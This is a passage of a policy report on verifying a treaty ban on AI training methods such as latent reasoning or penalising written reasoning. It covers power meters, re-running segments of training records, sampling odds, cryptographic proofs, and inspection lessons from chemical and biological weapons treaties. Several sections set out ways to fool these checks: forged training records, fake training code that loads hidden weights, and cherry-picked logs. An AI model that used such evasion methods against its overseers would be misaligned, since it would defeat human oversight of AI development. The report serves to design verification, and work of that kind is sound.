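They estimate the lowest energy per hidden operation at 0.51 trillionths of a joule. If the declared work uses 42 per cent of a chip's capacity, the spread in energy per operation leaves room for hidden work equal to about 0.90 of the chip's capacity (1.09 × 0.42 ÷ 0.51), and uncertainty about idle power and other overhead adds 0.26. The total of 1.16 can exceed 1 because chips perform some kinds of operation faster than the declared kind. The meter alone therefore can't rule out a hidden workload larger than the chip's full capacity at its declared rate. This is a worst case, but the experiments showed that the true maximum is at least 0.41.

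The limit falls to 0.34 if inspectors can re-run the declared work and know the chip's clock speed, though nobody can yet reliably observe that speed from outside. With further assumptions about the hidden work and the overhead, it falls to 0.059. If the 0.059 limit also held for H100s, a site with 10,000 of them could still hide a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 20 days.

A power meter is therefore better at revealing that training is happening than at limiting its size. At a site that has declared only inference, the rhythm of a large training run could expose it long before 20 days had passed. A second run would be much easier to miss at a site that has declared some training, because the rhythm is expected there.

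Outside monitoring can help enforce a method ban only by limiting how much training goes undeclared. If chip tracking works and governments search their own territory in good faith, a secret training run would have to use a small site, which would make it slow, or a registered site, where someone might notice it. Small sites will become more dangerous as algorithms improve, and they won't become easier to find. Outside monitoring also can't detect when a company declares a training run but lies about the method. Inspectors would need the training record to catch that.

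## Checking how a declared model was trained

Training is a long series of weight updates, and the code, the data and the starting weights determine each update almost exactly. An inspector who has the training record can therefore rerun a few segments of the training and check whether they produce the weights the company reported. The record has to contain the code, the settings, the data in the order of use, and copies of the model saved during training. Computer scientists have been developing this kind of check since 2021. It works well on small models that learn from fixed data, but it is much less developed for reinforcement learning, where a company would grade its model's written reasoning.

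### From ownership disputes to treaties

Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed the original scheme, proof-of-learning, in 2021 to settle disputes about who owns a model. A thief can copy the finished weights but won't have the intermediate copies saved during training. The owner shows the whole training record, and a checker picks some neighbouring pairs, repeats the training between them, and confirms that the result is close to the second copy. Other researchers soon found ways to fake such records.

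*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapted the idea to rules on AI training. A government that breaks a treaty is a tougher opponent than a thief, because it has the true record to work from and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than the training cost. In Shavit's design, AI chips save snapshots of the weights in their memory at random moments. For each snapshot inspectors find, the company must supply a record that explains how training produced those weights. Shavit defined the requirements for a secure check of the record but left designing the check as an open problem.

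In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) addressed part of that problem, how to prove what data a model was trained on. They ran their main tests on GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights. Four of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared rely on some form of proof of training.

### Committing, sampling and re-running

Suppose a company declares a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations and states that its graders never read the chain of thought. The company saves copies of the model at regular intervals, dividing the run into 10,000 segments.

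Before training starts, the company gives the inspectors hashes (digital fingerprints) of its code, settings and data. During the run, it adds a hash of each saved copy of the model. A standard technique called a Merkle tree combines these hashes in pairs until only one is left, so a single short string represents all the copies. The company can later prove that any one copy was among them by revealing 14 other hashes. Software can automate this record-keeping. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working prototype that signs and hashes the records of each training job so that outsiders can detect later tampering, but so far it only covers models that make predictions from tables or images.

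The company has to commit early because otherwise it could work backwards from the finished model to a harmless-looking history. In the crudest forgery, it would claim that the finished weights were the random starting weights and that no training had taken place. Choi and colleagues propose calculating the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the data. If the company later changes even one character in the data, both change completely, and the saved copies no longer fit the record.

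Once the company has committed, the two sides choose the segments to check. Each side could contribute a secret number, with the sum determining the choice, so that neither can control it. The company then brings the files for those segments to a computer that both sides trust, which repeats the training.

Re-running the training will not reproduce the model exactly. Computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. A machine that keeps three digits and adds 0.004 to 1.00 twice gets 1.00 both times, because it rounds the small amount away. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.01. AI chips add long lists of numbers in whatever order is fastest, which differs between types of chip. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that an honest re-run therefore produces a different hash, so a mismatch between hashes does not prove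 that the declaration was false.

Inspectors need a tolerance instead. Choi and colleagues use a measure from the proof-of-learning literature:

error = distance between the re-run weights and the declared weights ÷ distance the weights moved during the segment

A segment passes if the error is small, but a tolerance wide enough to allow for the noise in honest training may also leave room for cheating. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding hidden changes to some weight updates to alter particular answers of Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese language model. When the saved copies were 2,000 updates apart, every attack passed a check that set its tolerance by the distance between weights.

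Their own method stopped all of them. It compares the slopes of the loss at the two end points weight by weight, so averaging can't hide a large difference in a few weights. They set the tolerance by measuring the noise in honest runs on ten types of Nvidia and AMD chips. The method also caught every simpler shortcut they tried, such as skipping a tenth of the data in an update or changing a single token of the input.

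For a fine-tuning run that makes a million updates to about 25 million weights, checking 5 per cent of the segments would add about 14 per cent to the computation required. Saving a copy of the weights every 2,000 updates instead of every update would reduce storage from roughly 100 terabytes to 50 gigabytes. A single copy of a frontier model can take up terabytes, so a company would want to save as few as possible. Choi and colleagues suggest that the company could repeat a chosen segment on its own chips, saving copies more often, so that inspectors could re-run only a small piece of it.

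### The odds of catching a violation

Suppose a fraction f of the segments break the rule and inspectors re-run n segments at random. Each pick misses the violation with probability 1 − f, and the company escapes only if every pick misses:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

If 1 per cent of the segments break the rule and inspectors re-run 300, the chance that their sample includes no violation is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 per cent. The inspectors therefore catch the violation about 95 per cent of the time.

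| Segments that break the rule | Re-runs for a 95 per cent chance of detection | Share of a 10,000-segment run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 29 | 0.3 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 299 | 3 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 | 30 per cent |

Re-running 3 per cent of a 10<sup>24</sup>-FLOP run would take 1,000 H100s about 21 hours at 40 per cent of their rated speed. Re-running the same share of a 10<sup>26</sup>-FLOP run, about the size of the largest today, would take them nearly three months.

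The formula overstates the chance of detection if a re-run can miss a violation. If re-running a bad segment reveals the violation only half the time, 300 re-runs will catch the company 78 per cent of the time instead of 95.

Honest segments can also fail. When Su and colleagues applied a tolerance measured in one setting to other settings, it wrongly rejected 0.055 per cent of honest segments on average and 1.1 per cent in the worst case. Over 300 re-runs, an honest company would fail at least one check 15 per cent of the time at the average rate and 96 per cent at the worst. A single failure should therefore lead to a second re-run, preferably on the type of chip the company used, rather than to an accusation.

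Random sampling is weakest against a forgery confined to one place. A company could use the banned method early in a secret run, finish that run lawfully, and replace the early part of the record with copies from a different, lawful run. Only the segment where the two runs meet would be false, and a random sample of 300 segments out of 10,000 would include it 3 per cent of the time.

To catch this, inspectors need a test that takes little enough computation to run on every segment. Choi and colleagues found one that uses the fact that a model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen, an effect that fades as training continues. After a false join, the model lacks this advantage on the earlier text that the record says it learned from, and its weights change by an unusually large amount. Testing 1 per cent of the data in every segment takes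 about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the training itself. The test still misses small amounts of undeclared data added to a few segments.

Re-running has another weakness. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes "training" code that copies in finished weights hidden in the data instead of calculating an update. A re-run of such code would match perfectly. A person or program therefore has to check that the code actually trains a model, and the working paper lists developing such checks as an open problem.

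### Evidence for each candidate ban

A re-run can only confirm that the declared code produced the model. Inspectors must then examine the code for a banned method, and some methods are much easier to find than others.

Latent reasoning is the easiest case to check. The code specifies the architecture, the sizes of the weight tables must match it, and every training segment normally uses the same architecture. Successfully re-running one segment would therefore be almost enough. Inspectors should always include the last segments, because a developer could train an ordinary model and add loops near the end. They should also compare the hash of the final copy with that of the model the company uses, and check how many loops that model runs.

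A penalty on written reasoning applies only during reinforcement learning, so inspectors can save work by re-running segments from that stage alone. Suppose reinforcement learning takes up 1,000 of the 10,000 segments and the company graded reasoning in 100 of them. Those 100 are 1 per cent of the whole run but 10 per cent of the reinforcement learning, so re-running 29 randomly chosen segments from that stage is about as likely to catch at least one of them as re-running 299 from the whole run.

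But reinforcement learning is hard to repeat. The model writes its own training data, and a tiny rounding difference can change one word and then everything after it. Because the data don't exist before the run, the company can't commit to them in advance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this as a gap in Choi and colleagues' protocol, and Su and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning either.

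A ban on grading reasoning may not require inspectors to repeat everything. If the company logs the model's attempts and their scores, the trusted computer could:

- give the logged attempts to the declared grader and confirm the scores;
- repeat the weight update from those scores and compare the result with the next saved copy;
- calculate how probable each logged attempt was for the model at that point, to confirm that the model could have written it;
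- swap the reasoning in some attempts, as in the test of the draft clause, and see whether the scores change.

The last test would also reveal an accident like Google's or Anthropic's, because it measures what the grader responds to, whatever the company believes about its own code.

A determined company could still get around all four tests. It could have the model write 80 attempts at each problem, discard those whose reasoning mentions cheating, and log eight of the rest. The model did write those eight, and the grader did ignore their reasoning, but the company has still selected attempts by the content of their reasoning, which the draft clause forbids. Inspectors could detect this by having the saved copy write fresh attempts at the same problems. If 10 per cent of the fresh attempts mention a shortcut but only 2 per cent of 1,000 logged ones do, the company would need to explain the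 difference. Writing the discarded attempts also takes computing time that the declared run doesn't account for.

AI-run research may leave no trace in the record, because the same code produces the same model whether a person or an AI system devised it. If the treaty required a named person to approve each large run, the company could hash the signed approval along with the code. The hash would prove only that the approval existed before training began. The small experiments that led to the method would be in other records, if the company kept any.

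The record also wouldn't show who wrote the training text, so it could miss distillation from a banned model.

### What a finished model reveals by itself

Inspectors might get access to a finished model but not its training record, for instance if the company has published the weights or claims to have lost the files.

Inspectors could still learn a good deal about the architecture from the weights, which show how many layers the model has and how wide they are. That is most of the information needed to calculate opaque serial depth. The number of loops is usually set in the code, but inspectors could estimate it by running the model with several settings, since a model trained with four loops should do noticeably worse with one.

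The weights provide much less information about the grading. If a model rarely mentions shortcuts in its reasoning, the cause may be a banned penalty or lawful training, or the model may take few shortcuts. Behavioural tests can justify a request for the record, but they can't establish whether a banned penalty was used.

Testing a finished model's performance may reveal little about how it was trained. Su and colleagues trained an image classifier honestly and then again with ten deliberate manipulations, each meant to make it misclassify a chosen picture. All ten worked, but overall accuracy fell only from 93.14 to 93.06 per cent, so someone running the usual tests would not have noticed them. These were planted errors rather than a banned training method, but a company could hide a banned method in the same way if the method had little effect on test scores.

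### Proofs that need no trusted computer

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of proving that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs. In principle, a company could use one to prove that it had trained its model with an approved program, without anyone having to see the data or the weights or build a trusted computer.

Proving how a model was trained still takes far too long for large models. Kaizen, one of several systems compared in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), takes 882 seconds to prove a single training step of an image model with 10 million weights. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, which is twelve times as large, for 18,000 steps. At Kaizen's speed, proving that many steps would take about six months even for the smaller image model. Frontier models have tens of thousands of times as many weights as the image model.

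Proofs of fine-tuning take much less computation if most of the weights stay fixed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports proving times of about 17 to 31 seconds per step for a technique that trains only a small add-on to the model. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take two to four days, and a laptop could check the final proof in a fifth of a second. A company might well penalise written reasoning in a short fine-tuning stage like this. A proof about reinforcement learning would also have to cover the model's attempts and the grader, which would take more computation.

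Liang and colleagues avoid the heavy computation of proving how a model was trained by proving its test score instead. The company commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the company proves the model's score on them. They estimate that a proof for a model with 13 billion weights would take 131 seconds, after a longer one-time step to commit the weights, and that checking it would take less than half a second. The proof also confirms that the model has the declared architecture, which would be useful for a ban on latent reasoning. But the auditor has to know the architecture, which the company may want to keep secret. The proof also doesn't show how the model was trained, so it can't help with a ban on grading reasoning.

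For the foreseeable future, inspectors will have to check large training runs by sampling and re-running parts of them, and someone will have to build a computer that both sides trust.

### Who sees the code, and when this could work

In the protocol by Choi and colleagues, the inspector sees the code, the data and the weights. An American company would be unlikely to give these to a Chinese official, as would a Chinese company to an American official. Shavit suggests giving inspectors only hashes at first. The company would later load the full record onto a cluster with no connection to the outside world, which would report only whether the checks passed.

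*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, develops this into a larger system. States would jointly build and guard a neutral data centre. Companies' own data centres would produce hashes of the code and data they use. One way to do this is with confidential computing, which some leading chips already have. It keeps data secret from the machine's owner and can certify which program ran. Alternatively, separate devices on the network could hash all traffic. Either way, the company would later take the matching files to the neutral data centre for testing.

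Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. They think engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months. New features inside the chips would take several years, because chip design is slow and secretive and nobody can inspect an entire finished chip without destroying it.

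The five-year estimate comes from expert judgement rather than a trial, but its assumptions are cautious. For example, Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres and that algorithms may improve rapidly. They also stress that nothing will happen without political will.

Other assessments are less hopeful about the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing "a tall order" and says that most of the mechanisms it reviews need years of research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) still rates proofs of learning and training as requiring research and development. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers only a schematic design for a network device.

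A neutral data centre would also need suitable chips. If an American company trains on Google's chips and a Chinese one on Huawei's, the centre may need both, or a tolerance wide enough to cover the difference between their results. Su and colleagues' results with Nvidia and AMD chips are encouraging, but they concern small fine-tuning jobs.

It is also unclear whether people would have to read the code. An automatic test can swap the reasoning and compare the scores without showing anyone the grader. Code that only imitates training would be harder to catch automatically, and a person who reads it will remember any trade secrets it contains. One compromise would be to have software check every record and show people only the passages it can't resolve.

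Inspectors would want to keep some of their tests secret too, so that companies can't prepare for them. Shavit notes that nuclear inspectors do this. Companies would worry, though, that a secret test might copy their data. Restricting each test's output to "pass" or "fail" would limit how much could leak.

States could start checking before all of this is ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors could read the grading code on the company's premises and take nothing away. This would be more intrusive than a re-run, and less reliable because inspectors could not be sure that the code they were shown was the code used to train the model. It would still catch careless companies and honest mistakes. Meanwhile, engineers could test the full procedure on smaller models.

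### Runs missing from the record

An accurate record of one training run is not evidence about any other run. Shavit points out that a company that published perfect records of its large runs might also have trained models it never disclosed.

A treaty could reduce the benefit of training a model secretly by requiring a record for every model in widespread use. Inspectors would compare the hash of the model on the company's servers with the final hash in the record. A company could not then openly sell a secretly trained model, but it could still use the model for its own research, and a government could use one for military planning.

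The chip snapshots in Shavit's design are meant to close this gap, because an undeclared run would leave snapshots that match no declared record. Shavit estimated that inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching any run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP within a month of its end. That would take around 232 inspectors, fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate assumes ten million chips worldwide, but there are now about twice as many frontier AI chips, which would roughly double the work. It also assumes that the chips have tamper-resistant software to take the snapshots, which today's chips lack.

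The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require owners to power off any chips that inspectors can't verify, and inspectors would make sure the chips stayed off. States might accept this in a treaty meant to stop dangerous AI development altogether, but they would be much less likely to accept it in a method ban, which is supposed to let most training continue.

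## Inspecting sites and interviewing people

No one has yet built a computer that two rival states would both trust to re-run training. Until someone does, checking how a company trained its models will largely depend on people who visit the company, read its code and question its staff. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has provided for inspections since 1997, while parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) negotiated over inspections for more than six years without reaching an agreement.

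### Routine inspections of the chemical industry

In 2025 inspectors from the OPCW, which implements the CWC, carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). They went to 11 sites with Schedule 1 chemicals (the most dangerous), 49 with Schedule 2 chemicals, 10 with Schedule 3 chemicals and 130 that make unlisted organic chemicals. The OPCW cut the number of inspections during the Covid-19 pandemic and planned to return to 241 a year by 2027.

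A site with Schedule 2 chemicals gets at least 48 hours' notice, and inspectors can stay for up to 96 hours. Sites in the two less dangerous categories get five days' notice and a visit of at most 24 hours. Inspectors tour the plant, compare its equipment and records with the declaration, and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals that should not be there.

Governments need domestic laws to make companies let inspectors in. British law requires companies and universities that work with certain toxic chemicals to admit the OPCW. British officials contact about 350 organisations a year to collect information, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. But 62 of the CWC's 193 members still have only partial legislation or none, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference*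 (2025).

Inspections also depend on members paying their share. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million yearly budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full. The OPCW's new head told staff that operations would pause in December. The agency's reserve fund can cover only about five weeks of work.

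An AI inspectorate that relied on the United States and China for most of its money would be just as exposed. A yearly fee of $5 on each of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips would raise about $100 million a year, more than the OPCW's budget. Governments would still have to collect the fee, but the funding would not depend on a yearly vote in any one parliament.

### Protecting trade secrets during a visit

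A chemical company may worry that an inspector will learn a valuable recipe. The CWC addresses this through managed access, which the treaty describes most fully for inspections of suspected violations. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It may also have the inspectors pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If the host keeps something hidden, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying.

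The OPCW also has rules on what its staff may do with the information they collect. Its deputy head called these rules essential because the inspections are so intrusive, according to the OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025).

Chemical sampling can reveal a violation without revealing much else. Inspectors bring a portable instrument that separates the chemicals in a sample and breaks each one into fragments. Software compares the fragments' masses with a database of mass patterns approved by the OPCW's Executive Council. In its "blinded" mode, the software shows only matches with relevant chemicals, so the inspectors don't see what else is in the sample. They rarely use this technique at industrial sites, with only six sampling missions planned for 2025.

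Important samples can go to outside laboratories. When Ukraine asked the OPCW to identify chemicals from the battlefield, two laboratories separately confirmed the presence of CS, a riot control agent that the CWC forbids as a method of warfare.

Managed access would suit AI companies fairly well. A company could hide its data sources and most of its settings but show inspectors the lines of code that send text to a grader. If it used 200 graders, the inspectors could choose 30 at random to check. If a tenth of the graders read the model's written reasoning, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96 per cent of the time. The inspectors should also take a digital fingerprint of the code they see and check that it matches the company's declaration.

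A database of banned code would be much less useful than the chemical one, because an engineer can write the same penalty on reasoning in many ways, while sarin always produces the same pattern. States could instead agree on a library of tests. One test would swap the reasoning in a model's attempts and check whether the scores change. Another would calculate the model's opaque serial depth. Both sides would examine the tests beforehand. The company would then run them while inspectors watched, and would reveal only the results.

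### Inspections on demand

Routine inspections cover declared sites, so a government can evade them by cheating elsewhere. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that this happened repeatedly in nuclear arms control. Inspectors under an early system focused on declared nuclear sites and failed to detect secret ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, which led governments to greatly strengthen the system. According to Baker, the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, although few states are known to have attempted serious violations under them.

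Under the CWC, any member can request a challenge inspection of any place in another member state, including undeclared sites. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country. It can't refuse the inspection, but it can manage the inspectors' access and keep them outside the site for up to 108 hours after arrival.

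No member had requested a challenge inspection by 2025, 28 years after the treaty took effect. The OPCW must still maintain a high standard of readiness for one and tell its Council about any problems, according to its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

Governments have good reasons to hesitate before requesting an inspection. A request amounts to a public accusation, and the accuser looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. The accuser may also have to reveal what its spies know, and the accused state can retaliate with its own request. When Benin, Chad and Mauritania raised allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan in 2025, they asked for clarification instead, a milder procedure under the same article. By March 2026 the OPCW had received no sufficiently substantiated request for further action, and it has no authority to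 open a case itself.

The United States has also weakened the threat of an inspection on its own territory. Its 1998 law implementing the CWC lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and forbids inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. The treaty allows neither restriction, and other governments can cite the law to justify their own.

AI negotiators could avoid much of this problem by giving each side a quota of short-notice visits that it doesn't have to justify. New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, let each side make 18 inspections a year without having to accuse the other of anything. But quotas don't protect inspections from wider political disputes. Wasil and colleagues report that Russia stopped allowing inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty six months later, citing Western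 support for Ukraine.

The CWC's timetable is also too slow for AI. Twelve hours' notice and a 108-hour delay add up to five days. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips could finish a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in that time, and an employee could delete the evidence in minutes. An AI treaty would therefore need to require companies to preserve records from the moment they receive notice. If code or logs disappeared after that, the company would have broken the treaty, whatever the files contained.

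### Why the biological treaty has no inspections

When governments negotiated the BWC around 1970, the Soviet Union opposed on-site inspections. Many Western officials accepted a ban they couldn't verify because they thought biological weapons had little military value. By the time negotiators finished the CWC in 1992, the superpowers were already inspecting each other's missile sites. Large chemical companies helped design the CWC's inspections and took part in trials, partly to improve the industry's reputation.

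The Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons programme after it signed the BWC. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly developed civilian medicines. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent American scientists found this plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, revealed the scale of the programme to British intelligence after defecting in 1989.

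American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. David Kelly, a British member of the team, later described how their hosts kept them out of some laboratories by claiming that quarantine rules applied. At one institute, technical staff admitted to working on smallpox, but senior officials contradicted them. In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's sites. The visits ended within a few years without foreign inspectors seeing Russia's military laboratories. Russian teams also visited plants owned by the American company Pfizer, and those visits made the US drug industry warier of inspections.

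In 1992 and 1993, experts from BWC states studied 21 possible verification measures. Some could be done from a distance, such as monitoring scientific publications, satellite images and trade. Others required access to a site, for example to take samples, check accounts, interview staff or examine them medically. The experts concluded that no single measure would be sufficient but that combinations could increase confidence in compliance.

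Formal talks on a protocol to the BWC began in 1995. The chairman's 2001 draft, about 200 pages long, would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories. A new international organisation would have made short visits to declared sites, some of them chosen at random, and investigated suspected violations.

On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that no changes could make it acceptable. American officials gave three main reasons:

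- A biological weapons programme can fit into a small laboratory and use the same equipment as lawful work, so inspectors would probably miss it.
- Visits would endanger commercial secrets and sensitive work on defence against biological weapons.
- A clean report from inspectors who could easily have missed a violation would give other countries false assurance.

Supporters of the protocol answered that it was never meant to provide certainty. They said declarations and visits would make cheating harder and give other governments a way to ask about suspicious sites. They also pointed out that managed access had protected chemical companies' secrets and that the draft gave hosts similar rights.

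The objection about detection was the strongest, because a visitor who gave two weeks' notice and had two days on site would have had little chance of finding a hidden project. The argument about false assurance is weaker. A clean visit gives false assurance only if a government treats it as a much better test than it is. If the government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a laboratory is cheating, and a visit would detect cheating only one time in ten, a clean visit should lower its estimate only to about 9 per cent.

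The talks collapsed, and members did not seriously return to verification until 2022, when they set up the current working group. In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone could trust, but he did not explain how it would work. AI could help compare states' yearly reports with trade records and scientific papers, but it couldn't reveal what happens inside a laboratory whose owner refuses access.

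The working group is due to make recommendations on seven subjects, including compliance and verification, to a conference in 2027. NTI reports that in August 2026 delegates made progress on a body to review new science but remained deeply divided over export controls. The group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned the meeting by video that AI could greatly increase the threat from biological weapons.

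### Whether AI training is more like chemistry or biology

An inspector's task depends on how big the site is, what evidence remains and how quickly someone can break the rule.

| | Chemical plant | Biology laboratory | Large training run | Small AI experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | A factory | A few rooms | A data centre that uses megawatts | A few rented chips |
| Lawful uses of the equipment | Many | Nearly unlimited | Nearly unlimited | Nearly unlimited |
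| Evidence left behind | Residues, sometimes for years | Little after sterilisation | The model, and any records kept | Possibly none |
| Main secrets | Recipes and customers | Microbe strains and unfinished drugs | Code, data and weights | Research ideas |
| Time needed for a serious violation | Months | Days or weeks | Days to months | Hours |

Large training runs are more like chemical production. The world probably has no more than about 1,300 data centres above 10 megawatts, and at the OPCW's full rate of 241 inspections a year, inspectors could visit all of them within six years. But inspectors checking a training method would spend most of their time with the developers. Perhaps a few dozen companies train models near the frontier, so inspectors could visit each one several times a year.

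Inspecting small experiments and code is more like inspecting biological research. An engineer can test a new way of grading reasoning on a few chips, delete everything and remember the result. The American objections of 2001 apply fully to such work. To police it, inspectors would have to enter universities, start-ups and homes, and they would still miss most of it.

A developer can completely delete a grader used in a large AI training run, while a chemist who makes nerve agent can't easily remove every trace from the building. Requiring developers to keep a training record is therefore as important as giving inspectors the right to visit.

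Secrecy is also a bigger obstacle in AI. Seeing a chemical reactor isn't enough to copy the factory, but a few remembered lines of code might save a competitor months of work. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let sensitive sites use more automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access. They compare monitoring a data centre from outside with a 1987 missile treaty, which let inspectors check vehicles leaving certain factories but not go inside. That approach suits a limit on computing better than a ban on a training method, because the method is in the code.

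Permanent inspectors are another option. Scher and colleagues point out that the US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. Placing two at each of 20 leading AI developers would take only 40 people. They could read every change to the grading code, and might notice an accident like those at Google and Anthropic within days. But they would also learn far more secrets than visiting inspectors, so governments might accept their own nationals in this role long before they accepted a rival's.

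Baker suggests starting with a limited system that states can expand later. Each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one. For example, the superpowers inspected each other's medium-range missiles before their long-range ones. A ban on a training method could start with visits to civilian companies that have declared a large training run. Military projects would be an obvious gap at first, but inspectors and companies would learn how to work together.

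### Interviewing researchers

Inspectors can also question the people who develop the methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research their agreement would restrict.

That number is small enough for regular interviews. If a pair of interviewers spent half a day on each researcher, including preparation, interviewing 10,000 researchers every year would take 5,000 days, or 25 pairs working 200 days each. For a treaty that only banned a few methods in large runs, interviewing a random tenth of these researchers would probably be enough, which would take five people.

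How useful interviews are would depend on what the ban covers. Many engineers would know if a large model used latent reasoning, because the architecture affects how they train and run it. Perhaps only three or four would know exactly what text a particular grader receives. If the company graded reasoning by accident, everyone involved might be unaware of it and honestly deny it.

Interviews are most useful for checking compliance with a rule that people must make the important decisions in AI research, because a signature doesn't prove that someone understood what they approved. An interviewer could pick ten approved training runs at random and ask the person who signed for each why they chose that method, what alternatives they rejected and what result would have made them stop. Someone who had only approved an AI system's proposal would struggle to answer, though companies would soon learn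 to coach their staff.

Interviewers need independent evidence to check the answers they get. In 1995, UN inspectors learned from suppliers that Iraq had imported about 40 tonnes of material for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq couldn't account for it, and in July it admitted making biological agents for weapons. It admitted much more after a senior official defected the following month. Interviewers checking AI training could use bills for rented chips, or reports from the contractors who build graders and score a model's output.

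Who else is present at an interview also matters. The CWC lets inspectors question staff at a site, but only with the inspected state's representatives present. Before the 2003 war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to interview scientists in private. Many scientists refused to speak without a witness or a tape recorder, probably because they feared their government. An employee of an AI company has less to fear from talking, but someone whose shares in the company are worth millions might still want a company lawyer present.

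Interviews can also lead inspectors to hidden sites, though not always in time. In August 2025, former Syrian weapons experts told the OPCW that a military base held 75 undeclared cylinders that could count as chemical weapons. Security problems delayed the visit until January 2026, and by then the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said they had been destroyed at a scrapyard.

### Protecting whistleblowers

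People who know about a violation may report it without waiting for an interviewer. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others:

chance of at least one report = 1 − 0.99<sup>number of people who know</sup>

The chance is 87 per cent if 200 people know, but only 18 per cent if 20 do. A company could therefore reduce its risk considerably by telling as few employees as possible, although that would make a large project harder to run.

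The Soviet case shows how low the rate of reporting can be. If an average of 20,000 people worked in the biological weapons programme from 1973 to 1989, they put in 320,000 person-years before the first senior scientist defected. Most of them knew only a small part of the programme, and they could have been imprisoned for speaking out. A similar government might keep an AI project secret for just as long. A treaty that relied on whistleblowers would therefore be easier to enforce in open countries than in closed ones, and American negotiators would surely notice this difference.

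Even in open countries, potential whistleblowers face serious obstacles. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. US law protects people who confidentially disclose trade secrets to American officials to report a suspected violation of law, but it doesn't extend that protection to people who disclose them to an international inspectorate. The European Union's AI Act protects people who report breaches of the Act, which are not the same as breaches of a treaty.

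An AI treaty should therefore require every member to let employees report directly to the inspectorate. It should make retaliation a violation and override private contracts that forbid such reports. It could also offer rewards like those of the US financial regulator, which pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties it collects in large cases. Such a reward might persuade an engineer who stands to lose a fortune in company shares by reporting.

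Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, so inspectors would need to check them against the training record. A good tip makes that check much easier. Suppose a company broke the rule in 10 of a run's 10,000 segments. Inspectors choosing segments at random, without repeats, would need to re-run about 2,600 for a 95 per cent chance of finding a bad one. If an engineer directed them to 100 segments that included all 10 bad ones, re-running 25 would be enough for the same chance.

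### The American companies' outside auditors

In December 2026, six American companies promised the White House that they would each hire an external auditor by 31 December to check some of their safety work, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, will also set up internal teams to monitor model safety by that date. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

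The promises are voluntary, and the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish their work. The agreement doesn't include any Chinese companies. If the companies choose and pay the auditors, the auditors will have a reason to avoid upsetting them. Accounting has the same problem. Enron's auditor approved misleading accounts for years before Enron collapsed in 2001.

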